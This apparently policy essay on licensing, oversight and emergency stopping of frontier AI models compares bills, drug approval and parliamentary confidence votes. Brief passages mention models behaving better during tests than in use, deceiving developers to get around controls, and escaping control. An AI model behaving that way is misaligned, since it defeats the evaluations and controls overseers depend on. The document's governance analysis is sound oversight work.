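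Hawley and Blumenthal moved away from a licence in their later legislation. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would face heavy daily fines for violations. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, a developer could not deploy its system until it had shown that it complied with the programme. But a developer that handed over everything might have complied even if the test results were alarming, in which case the government would have the results but no power under the bill to block deployment because of them.

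The bill also keeps its definition of covered systems in place by default. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. If Congress was divided or busy, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶, even if developers had learned to build dangerous systems with smaller training runs.

### Is a model enough like a drug?

Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell think approval regulation is a poor fit for frontier AI at present, though they insist that they have not shown it to be impossible.

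One difficulty in licensing frontier AI is defining the product. Thousands of patients take the same drug, so regulators can combine doctors' reports about it. Reports about a model are harder to combine, because its developer keeps changing it and other companies build it into larger systems. When an incident occurs, the regulator has to work out which other versions share the fault. A developer whose model has lost its licence could also make a few changes and call the result a new product.

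Carpenter and Ezell's own account offers a partial reply. They observe that drug law itself helped to define the unit it regulates, through categories such as the "investigational new drug". A statute on AI could likewise specify which changes make a new model and extend the withdrawal of one model to closely related ones. Drawing that line would be difficult, but any rule about particular models requires it, including a voluntary one.

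The harder objection is that regulators know roughly what can go wrong with a new drug but know much less about the risks of a frontier model. Liver damage, for example, is a common danger in drug testing, and researchers have decades of data on how to detect it and how often it leads to a transplant or death. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that a model will help to cause a catastrophe, and some of the possible harms may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Advanced models may also learn to behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

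AI testing could improve as drug testing did, and a regulator that demanded results would speed this up. The FDA began without reliable clinical trials, and its standards developed along with pharmacology and statistics. It now approves many drugs on substitute measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because waiting to count deaths would take too long. But later improvements don't help an official who has to decide next month. The less the tests can show, the more that decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that its model is safe and nobody knows how, an honest official has to refuse every model, whereas if the regulator must prove danger and nobody knows how, every model is approved.

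The approval decision may also come too late to prevent harm. A drug that fails its trials can be shelved and is unlikely to hurt anybody, but a model awaiting approval is a file that somebody can steal, and a rival can sometimes build something similar. An overseer could therefore refuse permission on good evidence and still not keep the model out of use.

The usual answer is to start the approval process earlier. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point to *Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, for a scheme modelled on existing approval systems. Salvador proposes requiring approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards, but only for the largest projects. The first approval lets the regulator insist on good security before there is a model to steal. This answers the objection about timing reasonably well, but it makes the objection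 about uncertainty somewhat stronger, because the regulator must make its first decision with no model to test.

The last doubts concern enforcement. Unapproved medicines are hard to sell on a large scale, partly because insurers won't pay for them, and AI has no equivalent check. Carpenter and Ezell also note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while far fewer people monitor AI developers. But a frontier training run needs so much computing power that data centre owners can notice one, and Belfield estimates that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies worldwide. This holds as long as frontier training stays expensive.

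European drug regulators were more lenient than American ones for a long time, but they moved towards American standards. This history is a reason not to assume that countries will compete to weaken their AI rules, although some critics expect strict rules to drive developers abroad. AI may not follow the same pattern, since a developer can serve customers anywhere from a data centre in the most permissive country.

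Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should experiment with lighter rules and learn from them. The FDA's history followed this pattern. In 1906, Congress let the federal government inspect most medicines and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it added the requirement to prove that a drug works.

They also admit that a country can learn from a mistake only if it can still change its laws afterward, and the worst risks people attribute to frontier AI might leave it unable to. Whether to license now or experiment first depends mainly on how likely one thinks such a mistake is in the next few years.

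### Would a licence be constitutional?

Congress would need to pass an American licensing law, as LawAI also concluded, because courts expect an agency to have clear statutory authority before it claims such an important power. The law would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

One argument against licensing is that a model is speech, or at least a means of speaking. If so, requiring permission to release one is a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before the speech takes place, which courts generally presume is unlawful. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence for encryption software he had written. A district court agreed that his code was speech. The appeals court distinguished code that programmers read from code that only instructs a machine, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

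Mark and Scher expect courts to put a model's weights on the machine's side of that line, since nobody expresses ideas by discussing trillions of individual parameters. They think the training algorithms would get more protection, because engineers write and discuss them. They also think courts would protect text a person produces with a model, because it is the user's own speech and other people have a right to read it.

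Safety tests examine what a model writes, so opponents can argue that a licence that depends on the answers is a rule about the content of speech. Such a rule must pass strict scrutiny, and few do. The government has to show a compelling interest and a restriction narrowly tailored to it. Training is also imprecise, so making a model refuse dangerous requests may change how it answers harmless ones, including political ones.

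Supporters reply that the regulator regulates what the software does. American courts have upheld restrictions on exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions and on code that helps people make untraceable guns, without always deciding whether the code was speech. If a court treated a licence the same way, the government would need to show only that the rule is substantially connected to an important interest.

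Mark and Scher think the government could win even under strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an organisation to teach two designated terrorist groups about law and peaceful negotiation. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States, so a fairly speculative future harm was enough. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because that ban covered help to particular groups the government had already named, while a licence would cover release to the whole public. Their paper openly favours restricting dangerous AI, and a lawyer for a developer would read the same cases differently.

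The most important constraints on the design of a licence are the safeguards that courts have required of licensing schemes that restrain speech. These schemes must have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government must justify a refusal. Strict expiry conflicts with two of these safeguards. If a model must shut down because the agency is behind with its work, the developer has not had a prompt decision, and if the developer must prove the model safe at every renewal, it bears a burden that belongs to the government. If courts applied the safeguards in full, Congress might have to let a model run by default until an official gives a reason to stop it. Congress would have more freedom in designing the licence if courts treated it as neutral about content, because the safeguards would then not be compulsory.

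Constitutional due process matters more after approval than before it. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Before the government takes away a licence, courts usually require some kind of hearing in addition to the notice required by the Administrative Procedure Act. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. A statute that allows immediate suspension should therefore provide for a hearing soon afterwards.

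### The law in late 2026

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch. The assessment is largely about forbidden content, including political content, and much less about dangers such as cyberattacks. The authorities can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

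The European Union does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model. Developers whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that ignores a request to restrict or recall its model risks the same fine. The model stays on the European market until the Commission acts, so the default favours the developer.

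Congress has not passed a law that requires licences for frontier models or creates a federal power designed to stop them. The bill that has attracted the most attention is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits and assessments of developers, depending on their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license the independent organisations that assess developers, but the bill would not require licences for the models themselves.

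Under the FRONTIER Act, as WLRN describes it, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill's definitions would determine whether this power extends to switching off a model already in service. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month, would require developers to maintain a way to shut a system down.

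Requiring that harm be imminent before a model can be stopped would exclude the cases in which an early stop would be most useful. Suppose tests show that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, who would still need a year of laboratory work. The harm would be catastrophic but hardly imminent, and by the time it was imminent, stopping the model would no longer help. Such a standard protects developers against wrongful stops based on thin evidence, but overseers would miss more dangers.

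Anthropic has promoted a narrower power, according to a Politico report relayed in October 2026 by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the company's draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension. No other part of the government could suspend a model, and the bill would override certain state laws.

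One official could order a stop under the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's draft would require the department to go to court and persuade a judge, normally after the evaluators had raised the alarm. The model would keep running if the department declined to go to court or the judge disagreed. This process would give developers a hearing before an independent judge and a standard they knew in advance. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, having had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that summer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

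In Britain, nobody has the power to block the release of a frontier model because it is too dangerous. The government's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports a finding by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that regulators can neither test a system before release nor prevent its release if they consider the risk unacceptable. The committee's own report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), adds that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. A danger that spans several regulators' remits may therefore be the responsibility of none of them.

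In November a second committee, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The seventh, headed "Power to stop", is the lack of any power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment. The committee's main recommendations, as reported in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, would create a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it.

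These powers would cover a model's whole life, which neither the EU's rules nor the American bills clearly do. The committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session, but the powers are only recommendations, which the government can reject.

The committee would have ministers decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute supply the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the limits. This would leave the most political judgement to people who answer to Parliament. But if ministers put off defining an unacceptable risk, the regulator could suspend a service but would have no agreed standard for deciding when to do so.

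## Parliamentary confidence as a model for AI approval

A regulator will struggle to show that a developer has created an unacceptable risk if there is no agreed definition of one. A parliament, by contrast, can withdraw its confidence in a government without proving a breach. A majority can vote the government out over a scandal, or merely because a small party prefers to govern with different partners.

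Courts can check whether a licence holder met its conditions, but they generally do not review confidence votes, because those votes are political judgements. An assembly can also hold a confidence vote at almost any time it is sitting, so a prime minister who has followed every rule can still lose office within a day.

Political scientists have studied confidence votes as a way of controlling cabinets, so applying them to an AI model is an extrapolation from that research rather than a description of an existing scheme. Representative Jayapal's proposed charters are partly similar, since AI companies would depend on the vote of an elected assembly, but that vote would come only once every ten years.

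### Investiture and the ordinary no-confidence motion

In some countries, including Germany and Spain, a new government must win an investiture vote in the assembly before taking office. In Denmark and the United Kingdom, the head of state appoints the government, which stays in office until a majority votes against it. If the assembly is too divided for a majority to agree on anything, a new government can take office under the Danish rule but not, at least at first, under the German one.

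According to Hazan's working draft *Legislative Coalition Breaking* (2015), countries tend to make governments harder to remove where it is harder for them to take office. Where a government needs an absolute majority (more than half of all members) to take office, its opponents usually need one to remove it. Where it needs no investiture vote, a simple majority of those voting is often enough to remove it. Few countries give a government the strongest position, in which it can take office without a vote but is hard to remove.

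In an ordinary no-confidence motion, a member or group proposes that the government should leave office, and the assembly debates the proposal and votes on it. Sweden and Portugal require an absolute majority, but in many countries the motion passes if more members vote for it than against it. If it passes, the government resigns or calls an election. The members who voted for it don't have to agree on what should come next.

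The people who bring no-confidence motions usually expect to lose. Fleming, González-Bustamante and Schleiter (2022), in *Cabinet Reshuffles and Parliamentary No-Confidence Motions*, explain that most come from opposition parties trying to impress voters. In July 1962, after Harold Macmillan dismissed a third of his cabinet, the Labour opposition brought a motion against the British government. The motion failed by a wide margin, but it let Labour's leader call the reshuffle a confession of failure to a national audience. The paper's data on 16 democracies, mostly from around 1960 to 1999, include 140 motions. That is an average of about one every four years in each country, though Australia had 24 and the Netherlands had none.

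### Confidence votes that the government calls

A prime minister can also call a vote of confidence on a particular policy. On 22 July 1993, about twenty rebels in John Major's Conservative Party joined the opposition to defeat his motion on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Major immediately put his policy to a vote of confidence and said he would call an election if he lost. The polls pointed to a Conservative election defeat, in which many of the party's MPs would have lost their seats. The rebels gave in, and Major won by 339 votes to 299.

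Huber (1996), in *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies*, found a confidence vote procedure in all of the 18 democracies he examined except Iceland. Most prime ministers can use it without anyone's formal consent, and they can choose which proposal to attach it to and wait until the end of the debate to call the vote. In March 1995, members of the Italian parliament proposed more than 150 amendments to an austerity budget and adopted several expensive ones. Prime Minister Lamberto Dini called a confidence vote on a version without them and won.

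Huber's model shows where this power comes from. Suppose a party whose support the prime minister needs gets value u(x) from a policy x. The current policy is x₀, and the party would suffer a cost c if the government fell. It will accept the prime minister's proposal as long as

u(x) ≥ u(x₀) − c.

Suppose the party wants to spend £8 billion on a programme that now gets £6 billion, and its dissatisfaction grows by one unit for each billion the budget is above or below £8 billion. In an ordinary vote it would refuse any cut. If the fall of the government would add three units to its dissatisfaction, then in a confidence vote it will accept any budget down to £3 billion to avoid that outcome. A prime minister who wants to abolish the programme can therefore halve its budget, but only by making the vote a matter of confidence. When several parties can each bring the government down, the prime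 minister has to choose a policy that all of them would accept.

Members know that the prime minister can do this, so they may give way before anyone calls a vote. French prime ministers who used the procedure between 1979 and 2008 also lost public approval afterwards, by about as much as when economic growth fell by 1 per cent. Huber concluded that prime ministers mostly use it when the parties supporting them want to show voters their differences. A party can vote for what its supporters want, knowing that the prime minister will then force it to back down.

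Governments rarely lose confidence votes. Bromo, in *The Executive Trump Card*, counted 593 of them in 14 democracies between 1945 and 2021, and governments lost 14. They lost four of the 436 votes attached to a policy and ten of the 157 about confidence alone. Some of the defeats were extremely close, such as the 312 to 313 vote that brought down Romano Prodi's Italian government in October 1998. In three of the other defeats, German chancellors intended to lose.

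### Electing a successor

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with an absolute majority, a procedure called a constructive vote of no confidence. The drafters of the 1949 constitution remembered the Weimar Republic, which had about twenty cabinets in fourteen years. There, parties that could never have governed together could still combine to bring a government down.

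The Bundestag has used the procedure twice. By April 1972, several members had left Willy Brandt's coalition over its treaties with the Soviet bloc, and the opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, thought he had the votes to replace Brandt. He needed 249 and got 247. East Germany's secret police had bribed at least one opposition member to withhold his vote. Brandt stayed in office, but the next day the budget for his office failed on a 247 to 247 tie.

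Brandt escaped by calling a confidence vote that September and deliberately losing it, 233 to 248, with his ministers abstaining. The president could then dissolve the Bundestag, and Brandt won the election in November.

The second constructive vote succeeded. In September 1982 the Free Democrats left Helmut Schmidt's coalition and agreed to govern with the Christian Democrats. On 1 October the Bundestag elected Helmut Kohl by 256 votes to 235, and he replaced Schmidt the same day. Kohl wanted an election to confirm his position, so in December he called a confidence vote and lost it by 8 to 218, with most of his supporters abstaining. Gerhard Schröder did much the same in 2005 and Olaf Scholz in 2024.

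These votes also show how much the outcome can depend on the treatment of abstentions. A German chancellor needs the support of more than half of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Huber's table of voting rules gets the German rule backwards, since Kohl lost with only 218 votes against him, well short of half the Bundestag. In France, a government that stakes its survival on a bill wins unless more than half of all members vote against it, so abstentions help keep it in office.

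Six other countries had adopted the constructive vote by the time of Hazan's draft, with different restrictions. In Spain, a tenth of the deputies must sponsor the motion, the chamber must wait five days before voting, and sponsors of a failed motion can't sign another in the same session. Poland requires a seven-day wait. Belgium's lower house can instead reject a motion of confidence and then has three days to name a successor.

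Israel's current version requires the most detail. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the sponsors must submit a document listing who would hold each post, signed by the prospective prime minister and with the consent of every proposed minister. If they file the motion during a recess, the debate has to wait for the next session.

### How often the votes succeed

| Procedure | Countries and period | Votes or motions | Government lost |
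|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion | Austria, Denmark, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, from various dates to 2015 | 223 | 4 |
| Ordinary motion | Israel, first 53 years | 698 | 1 |
| Constructive motion | Germany, Spain, Hungary, Slovenia and Poland, to 2015 | 8 | 4 |
| Partly constructive motion | Israel, 2003–2013 | 588 | 0 |
| Vote called by the government | 14 democracies, 1945–2021 | 593 | 14 |

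The first four rows come from Hazan and the last from Bromo. Definitions vary between studies, so the totals are rough. For example, Hazan lists 166 motions in Austria since 1926, while Fleming and colleagues count five between 1959 and 1999.

Constructive motions succeed far more often than ordinary ones, but that doesn't make them an easier way to remove a government, because an opposition without an agreed candidate usually doesn't try. Eight cases is also a very small sample. Both of Spain's attempts had failed when Hazan was writing, but in June 2018 its parliament replaced Mariano Rajoy with Pedro Sánchez by 180 votes to 169.

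Requiring a no-confidence motion to name a successor does not necessarily discourage symbolic motions. After Israel's parliament adopted a partial version of this rule, under which the named candidate still had to form a government, the number of motions rose from about 13 a year to 58, and none passed. Hazan found no clear relationship between the restrictions on motions and their frequency, so requiring more sponsors may not prevent frivolous ones.

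The low success rates of no-confidence votes understate their effect, because a government that knows it will lose can resign or change its policy before the vote. But the number of lost votes would also be low if the assembly never challenged the government.

It is harder to say whether the constructive rule makes governments last longer. Research by Erik Damgaard, quoted by Hazan, found that it protects them against being brought down in a conflict, and *Party System Polarization* found that it often softens the destabilising effect of extreme parties. The results in Israel depend on the measure. Belgium's governments became clearly more stable after the country adopted the rule in the 1990s. But in the previous half-century its parliament had considered only three ordinary no-confidence motions and passed none, so the new rule can't have helped by blocking motions that used to succeed.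 It may have changed how parties bargained, or Belgium's other reforms of the time may explain the change. In Germany, some scholars likewise attribute the stability to the constructive vote and others to a stable party system.

Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson, in *Government Termination and Government Stability*, proposed to test whether governments complete their terms more often under the constructive no-confidence rule, and cautioned that a stable government may still be ineffective. Scholars also disagree about who gains power from the rule. Piersig's *Reconsidering Constructive Non-Confidence for Canada* examines a proposal by three Canadian scholars who expected it to reduce the executive's dominance. Hazan expects the opposite, because a government can survive even when most members oppose it. Brandt's survival in 1972 fits Hazan's view better.

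### A confidence vote on a deployed model

A whole legislature could vote on an AI model, but its hundreds of members have other work and would have little time to study it. A board of perhaps fifteen legislative appointees, some with technical training, would be more practical. The board would have a different decision to make under each procedure.

| Procedure | The board's decision | Timing | Result if no majority forms |
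|---|---|---|---|
| Investiture vote | Whether to allow a release | Before release and before major updates | The model stays off |
| Ordinary no-confidence motion | Whether to withdraw approval | When enough members request it | The model keeps running |
| Confidence vote called by a developer or minister | Whether to accept stated terms or lose the model | When the caller chooses | Depends on how abstentions count |
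| Constructive vote | Whether to replace the model with a named alternative | When members have an alternative to propose | The model keeps running |

An investiture vote would resemble the first decision on a licence, except that the board could refuse without finding that the developer had failed a test. A fifth of the board, or three members, might be enough to force a vote in the later procedures. Spain's ban on repeated motions would be risky because a researcher might find a serious new jailbreak the week after a motion failed. The board could instead adopt Poland's three-month wait between motions and add an exception for new evidence.

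Before any vote, members would need the model's latest test results, a record of incidents and an estimate of who depends on the model. They wouldn't have to meet a standard of proof, so they could act on early or incomplete evidence, but also on a newspaper story alone. Good information is therefore at least as important here as under a licence. If some of that information is classified, every member needs clearance, or those without clearance will have to vote based on what others tell them.

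A confidence vote that the developer could call would be the most dangerous variant. A company whose model runs inside thousands of businesses could demand that the board either accept weaker monitoring or switch the model off. In Huber's inequality, c is now the damage from a sudden stop, and the larger it is, the worse the terms the board will accept. The developer wouldn't have to make the threat openly. A law could reduce this leverage by letting developers request changes to their terms but barring them from making the model's continued operation depend on those requests. A minister who promoted the model could misuse the procedure in the same way.

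In a constructive vote, the board would have to choose a successor, and the obvious choice is an earlier model from the same developer. It has a longer record and usually weaker abilities, but it may share the flaw that caused the alarm. The other main option is a restricted version of the current model, perhaps one that can't run code or is open only to customers whose identities the developer has checked. This would keep more of the benefits, but it works only if the restriction prevents the dangerous use. Choosing a competitor's model would require the board to choose between commercial rivals, and customers could switch on their own anyway.

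The motion would have to be specific, like the Israeli document, and identify the version, the functions that stay on and the users who keep access. Copying the Israeli requirement of consent would be a mistake, because the developer could then block any removal by refusing to sign. The law could require the developer to keep a fallback ready, already reviewed by the board, while the main model is in service, though moving users to it would still take some preparation.

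The constructive rule is harder to justify for AI than for governments. A country always needs a government, but most users could manage without a particular model for a while or use another one. The rule makes more sense for a model that hospitals or security teams depend on than for a general chatbot.

### Majorities that agree only on removal

In March 1990, one of the two main parties in Israel's coalition secretly arranged a new majority and helped bring down the government by 60 votes to 55. It then failed to form its own government. After nearly three months of bargaining with small parties, the other main party returned to power with 61 of the 120 seats. Israelis called the episode the "stinky trick", and Hazan thinks its memory helped bring about the constructive rule.

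France had a similar problem in December 2024, when the left and the far right combined to remove Prime Minister Michel Barnier with 331 votes, though they had no intention of governing together. His successor, François Bayrou, lost a confidence vote nine months later by 364 to 194.

An AI board could divide in much the same way. Some members might object that a model refuses too few dangerous requests, and others that it refuses too many harmless ones. Together they could remove it, but the first group would object to a looser replacement and the second to a stricter one. If the board kept removing each replacement, businesses would have to keep rebuilding their products, and testers would always be working on a model they had only just received.

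A constructive rule prevents this by leaving the current model in place, which is a serious fault if the model is dangerous. Suppose six of the fifteen members want the model shut off, five want a restricted version and four want no change. Eleven members oppose the current arrangement, but the model keeps running because neither alternative has the eight votes it needs.

Deadlock of this kind tends to end by itself in governments. *Paralysed Governments* (2023), which covers 429 governments in 20 Western European countries, found that those facing high political constraints were significantly more likely to fall early. A government that can't pass laws has little to offer its supporters. An AI model doesn't depend on the board from day to day, so it can keep serving customers and earning money however long the deadlock lasts.

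Under the Belgian sequence, the board would first vote on whether it still trusted the model. If a majority said no, the board would have three days to agree on a replacement. If it couldn't, the developer would have to switch to the fallback that the board had already reviewed. This would let members who disagreed about the best replacement still stop a model they all thought unacceptable.

### Caretakers and loyal parties

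A government that has lost a vote of confidence or an election usually stays on as a caretaker until a new one is ready. By convention it handles routine business and avoids major new policies. Belgium's caretaker government stayed in office for more than 500 days in 2010–11 while the parties tried to form a new one.

A caretaker period for a model would let it serve existing customers while they prepared to move, without new customers or new tools. That is reasonable if the main worry is a slow decline in reliability, but much less so if the model can help someone attack a power grid, because the attacker may already be a customer. The developer would also have little reason to hurry. Under Israel's earlier version of the constructive rule, the candidate had to form a government within 42 days, or the country held an election. No election would decide what happens to a model, so the law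 would have to specify whether it shuts down or switches to a restricted version at the deadline.

Elections also make assembly members careful about removing a government. Conservative rebels risked losing their seats in 1993, but members of an appointed board would keep theirs whatever happened to the model. The board could therefore remove a model more freely than a parliament removes a government. This would make it easier to stop a dangerous model that is popular, but would also make wrongful removals more likely.

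Party discipline is the opposite danger. Governments won 579 of the 593 votes in Bromo's count, mostly because their own parties or coalition partners held enough seats. If a ruling party had staked its reputation on attracting AI companies and its appointees held a majority on the board, those appointees might approve every model, however bad the evidence. The opposition would bring motions after each well-publicised incident and lose them, but could still cite them to voters. A vote would at least put each member's decision on record, which an official can avoid by not acting on a revocation case.

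Long, staggered terms would make members less dependent on the party that appointed them. A secret ballot would also let them defy their leaders, but it would hide their decisions from the public and make their votes easier to sell. The Bundestag elects a chancellor by secret ballot, which helped conceal the bribery in 1972.

### When trust is a better test than compliance

Confidence has its clearest advantage over a licence when nobody knows in advance which conditions to set. Carpenter and Ezell's main doubt about licensing was that regulators don't know enough about how frontier models might fail. A board could respond to an ability nobody had foreseen when writing the rules. It could also consider whether the developer had been candid about problems, even if the developer's reports were all technically complete.

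Pure confidence is also a problem for the developer, which can do everything the board asked last month and still lose approval because the board's membership has changed. Under a licence, it can find out what it must do to keep its product on sale. The James Madison Institute's fear that governments will use approval to influence speech is also more serious under pure confidence, because a board that can withdraw approval without giving reasons doesn't need a pretext. Customers would bear some of the uncertainty, and small developers might find it harder to raise money than large ones with allies in the legislature.

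American law would make a pure version difficult. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A House vote of no confidence in a model would therefore have no legal force. Congress could come closer by approving models for short fixed terms, because it can decline to renew an approval without the president's signature. Each renewal would then need a new law. If Congress gave the decision to an executive board, courts would normally expect the board to give reasons, and "we no longer trust this system" probably wouldn't be enough. The British Parliament has more freedom to adopt the pure version.

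Speed is another limitation. Germany makes the Bundestag wait at least 48 hours, Spain five days and Poland seven, to give governments time to respond and members time to think. Those delays would be sensible before a permanent decision about a model but far too long while attackers were using a new jailbreak. An overseer would still need the power to order an immediate suspension.

The two approaches could work together, with a licence setting minimum conditions and a confidence vote covering problems those conditions missed. The vote might only suspend the model, perhaps for 60 days, while the regulator investigated and the developer replied. The regulator could end the approval permanently only by giving reasons that a court could review. The board could then act on a suspicion without making the final decision, but if the regulator hadn't finished within 60 days, the model's return would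 again depend on the default rule.

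## The evidence and the reviewers behind each renewal

Sixty days would be tight for such an investigation. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, took at least seven weeks to review one section of an Anthropic report on the risks of its models, going by the dates in METR's *Updates* (2026). A regulator deciding on a renewal would have more to examine, and much of the material would come from the developer.

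### What the overseer needs to know

An overseer needs test results for the model version now in service, and enough detail about the tests to interpret them. A model that fails to break into a practice network in two days might still succeed with better tools and a month of expert help. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their findings less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a developer can grant very little access and still argue that it has complied.

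Incident reports can reveal problems that the tests missed. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and to alert the relevant authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unless a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, an incident counts only if somebody has died or been injured, or if a catastrophe has occurred, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that stole $50 million without deceiving its developer might never appear in a report. An overseer would also want to hear about near misses. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that organisations with unusually good safety records in hazardous industries pay close attention to them.

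The overseer needs usage data to estimate how much harm a fault could do and how much a stop would do. The developer has an obvious reason to emphasise the harm from a stop. Outsiders may find that harm hard to check, because even METR's staff at Anthropic, who have the widest access the company gives any outside evaluator, are barred from customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

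### When a changed model counts as a new one

The overseer can use a record of changes to tell whether old evidence still applies. The record should give the date of each round of further training, each new tool and each change to the safeguards. If the developer tested a model in January and gave it a tool for running code in March, the January results are poor evidence about the model people use in April.

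An overseer needs a rule for deciding when changes to a model add up to a new model that needs its own review. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. But each large developer decides for itself when a model has changed enough to count, so two companies could make the same change and only one of them report it.

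The Act's definition of a frontier model is harder to get around because it counts the computing power used for the original training and all later fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by training in stages. However, computing power doesn't show whether a developer has added a tool or weakened a safeguard.

An overseer should also compare each version with the last one it reviewed. If a rule requires a new review only when a single update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 10%, ten updates that each raise the score by 5% would never trigger a review. The final model would still score about 63% higher than the one the overseer approved.

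Developers sometimes update a model to block a jailbreak. If every change needed approval first, attackers could keep using the jailbreak while the fix waited. The overseer could avoid this delay by letting developers install safety fixes immediately and reviewing them afterwards.

From January 2027, Illinois will bar developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew each year. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about the safety of its models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company covered.

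### Review time and review debt

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6. By April, selected companies were using the more capable Mythos. Fable 5 followed in June, and METR published a summary of its tests of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Even counting only these four models, Anthropic produced a new one about every ten weeks.

On 8 May, ten to fourteen weeks after the February report came out, METR published a review of one section, which covered the risks of AI automating research and development. According to METR (2026), the section's argument concerned Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had supplied customers with a stronger model before the review appeared. METR published reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, by which time Opus 5.5 had been released.

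These dates may overstate the work involved, since METR could have spent part of the time waiting for documents or agreeing on what it could publish. Narrower reviews can be much faster. METR describes an exercise in which one employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But an overseer that needs a full review before each renewal may often receive it after the developer has moved on to another model.

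Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two durations, or clocks, for every new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review. The team would establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do and what remains unexplained. Somebody has to define the review before it starts, because a team that kept going until it understood the model completely might never finish.

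A developer has what they call "review debt" if it trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the serious uncertainties, incidents and new abilities found in the last one. Comparing build time with review time can help detect this debt but can't measure it, because a model that took six months to build and eight to review is not necessarily dangerous, and a team can finish a bad review quickly.

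Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and one team needs three months to review it. Each year the team completes four reviews while the developer releases six models, so after two years the team is four models behind. Hiring a second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end a month after the next model came out. To close that gap, the reviewers would have to start earlier or do less, or the developer would have to wait.

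Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a completion rule for deciding when a developer must wait. The developer would publish in advance a list of tasks, such as certain tests and a review of serious incidents, that it must finish before its next major step. It could also go ahead by explicitly accepting an uncertainty it hadn't resolved. This exception could defeat the rule's purpose unless someone outside the company decides which uncertainties are acceptable.

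Developers would have reasons to manipulate the clocks, for instance by starting the building clock late. Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would therefore keep both clocks, record the building time in stages and hold the original logs. Until such a supervisor exists, developers would keep their own clocks and publish their definitions.

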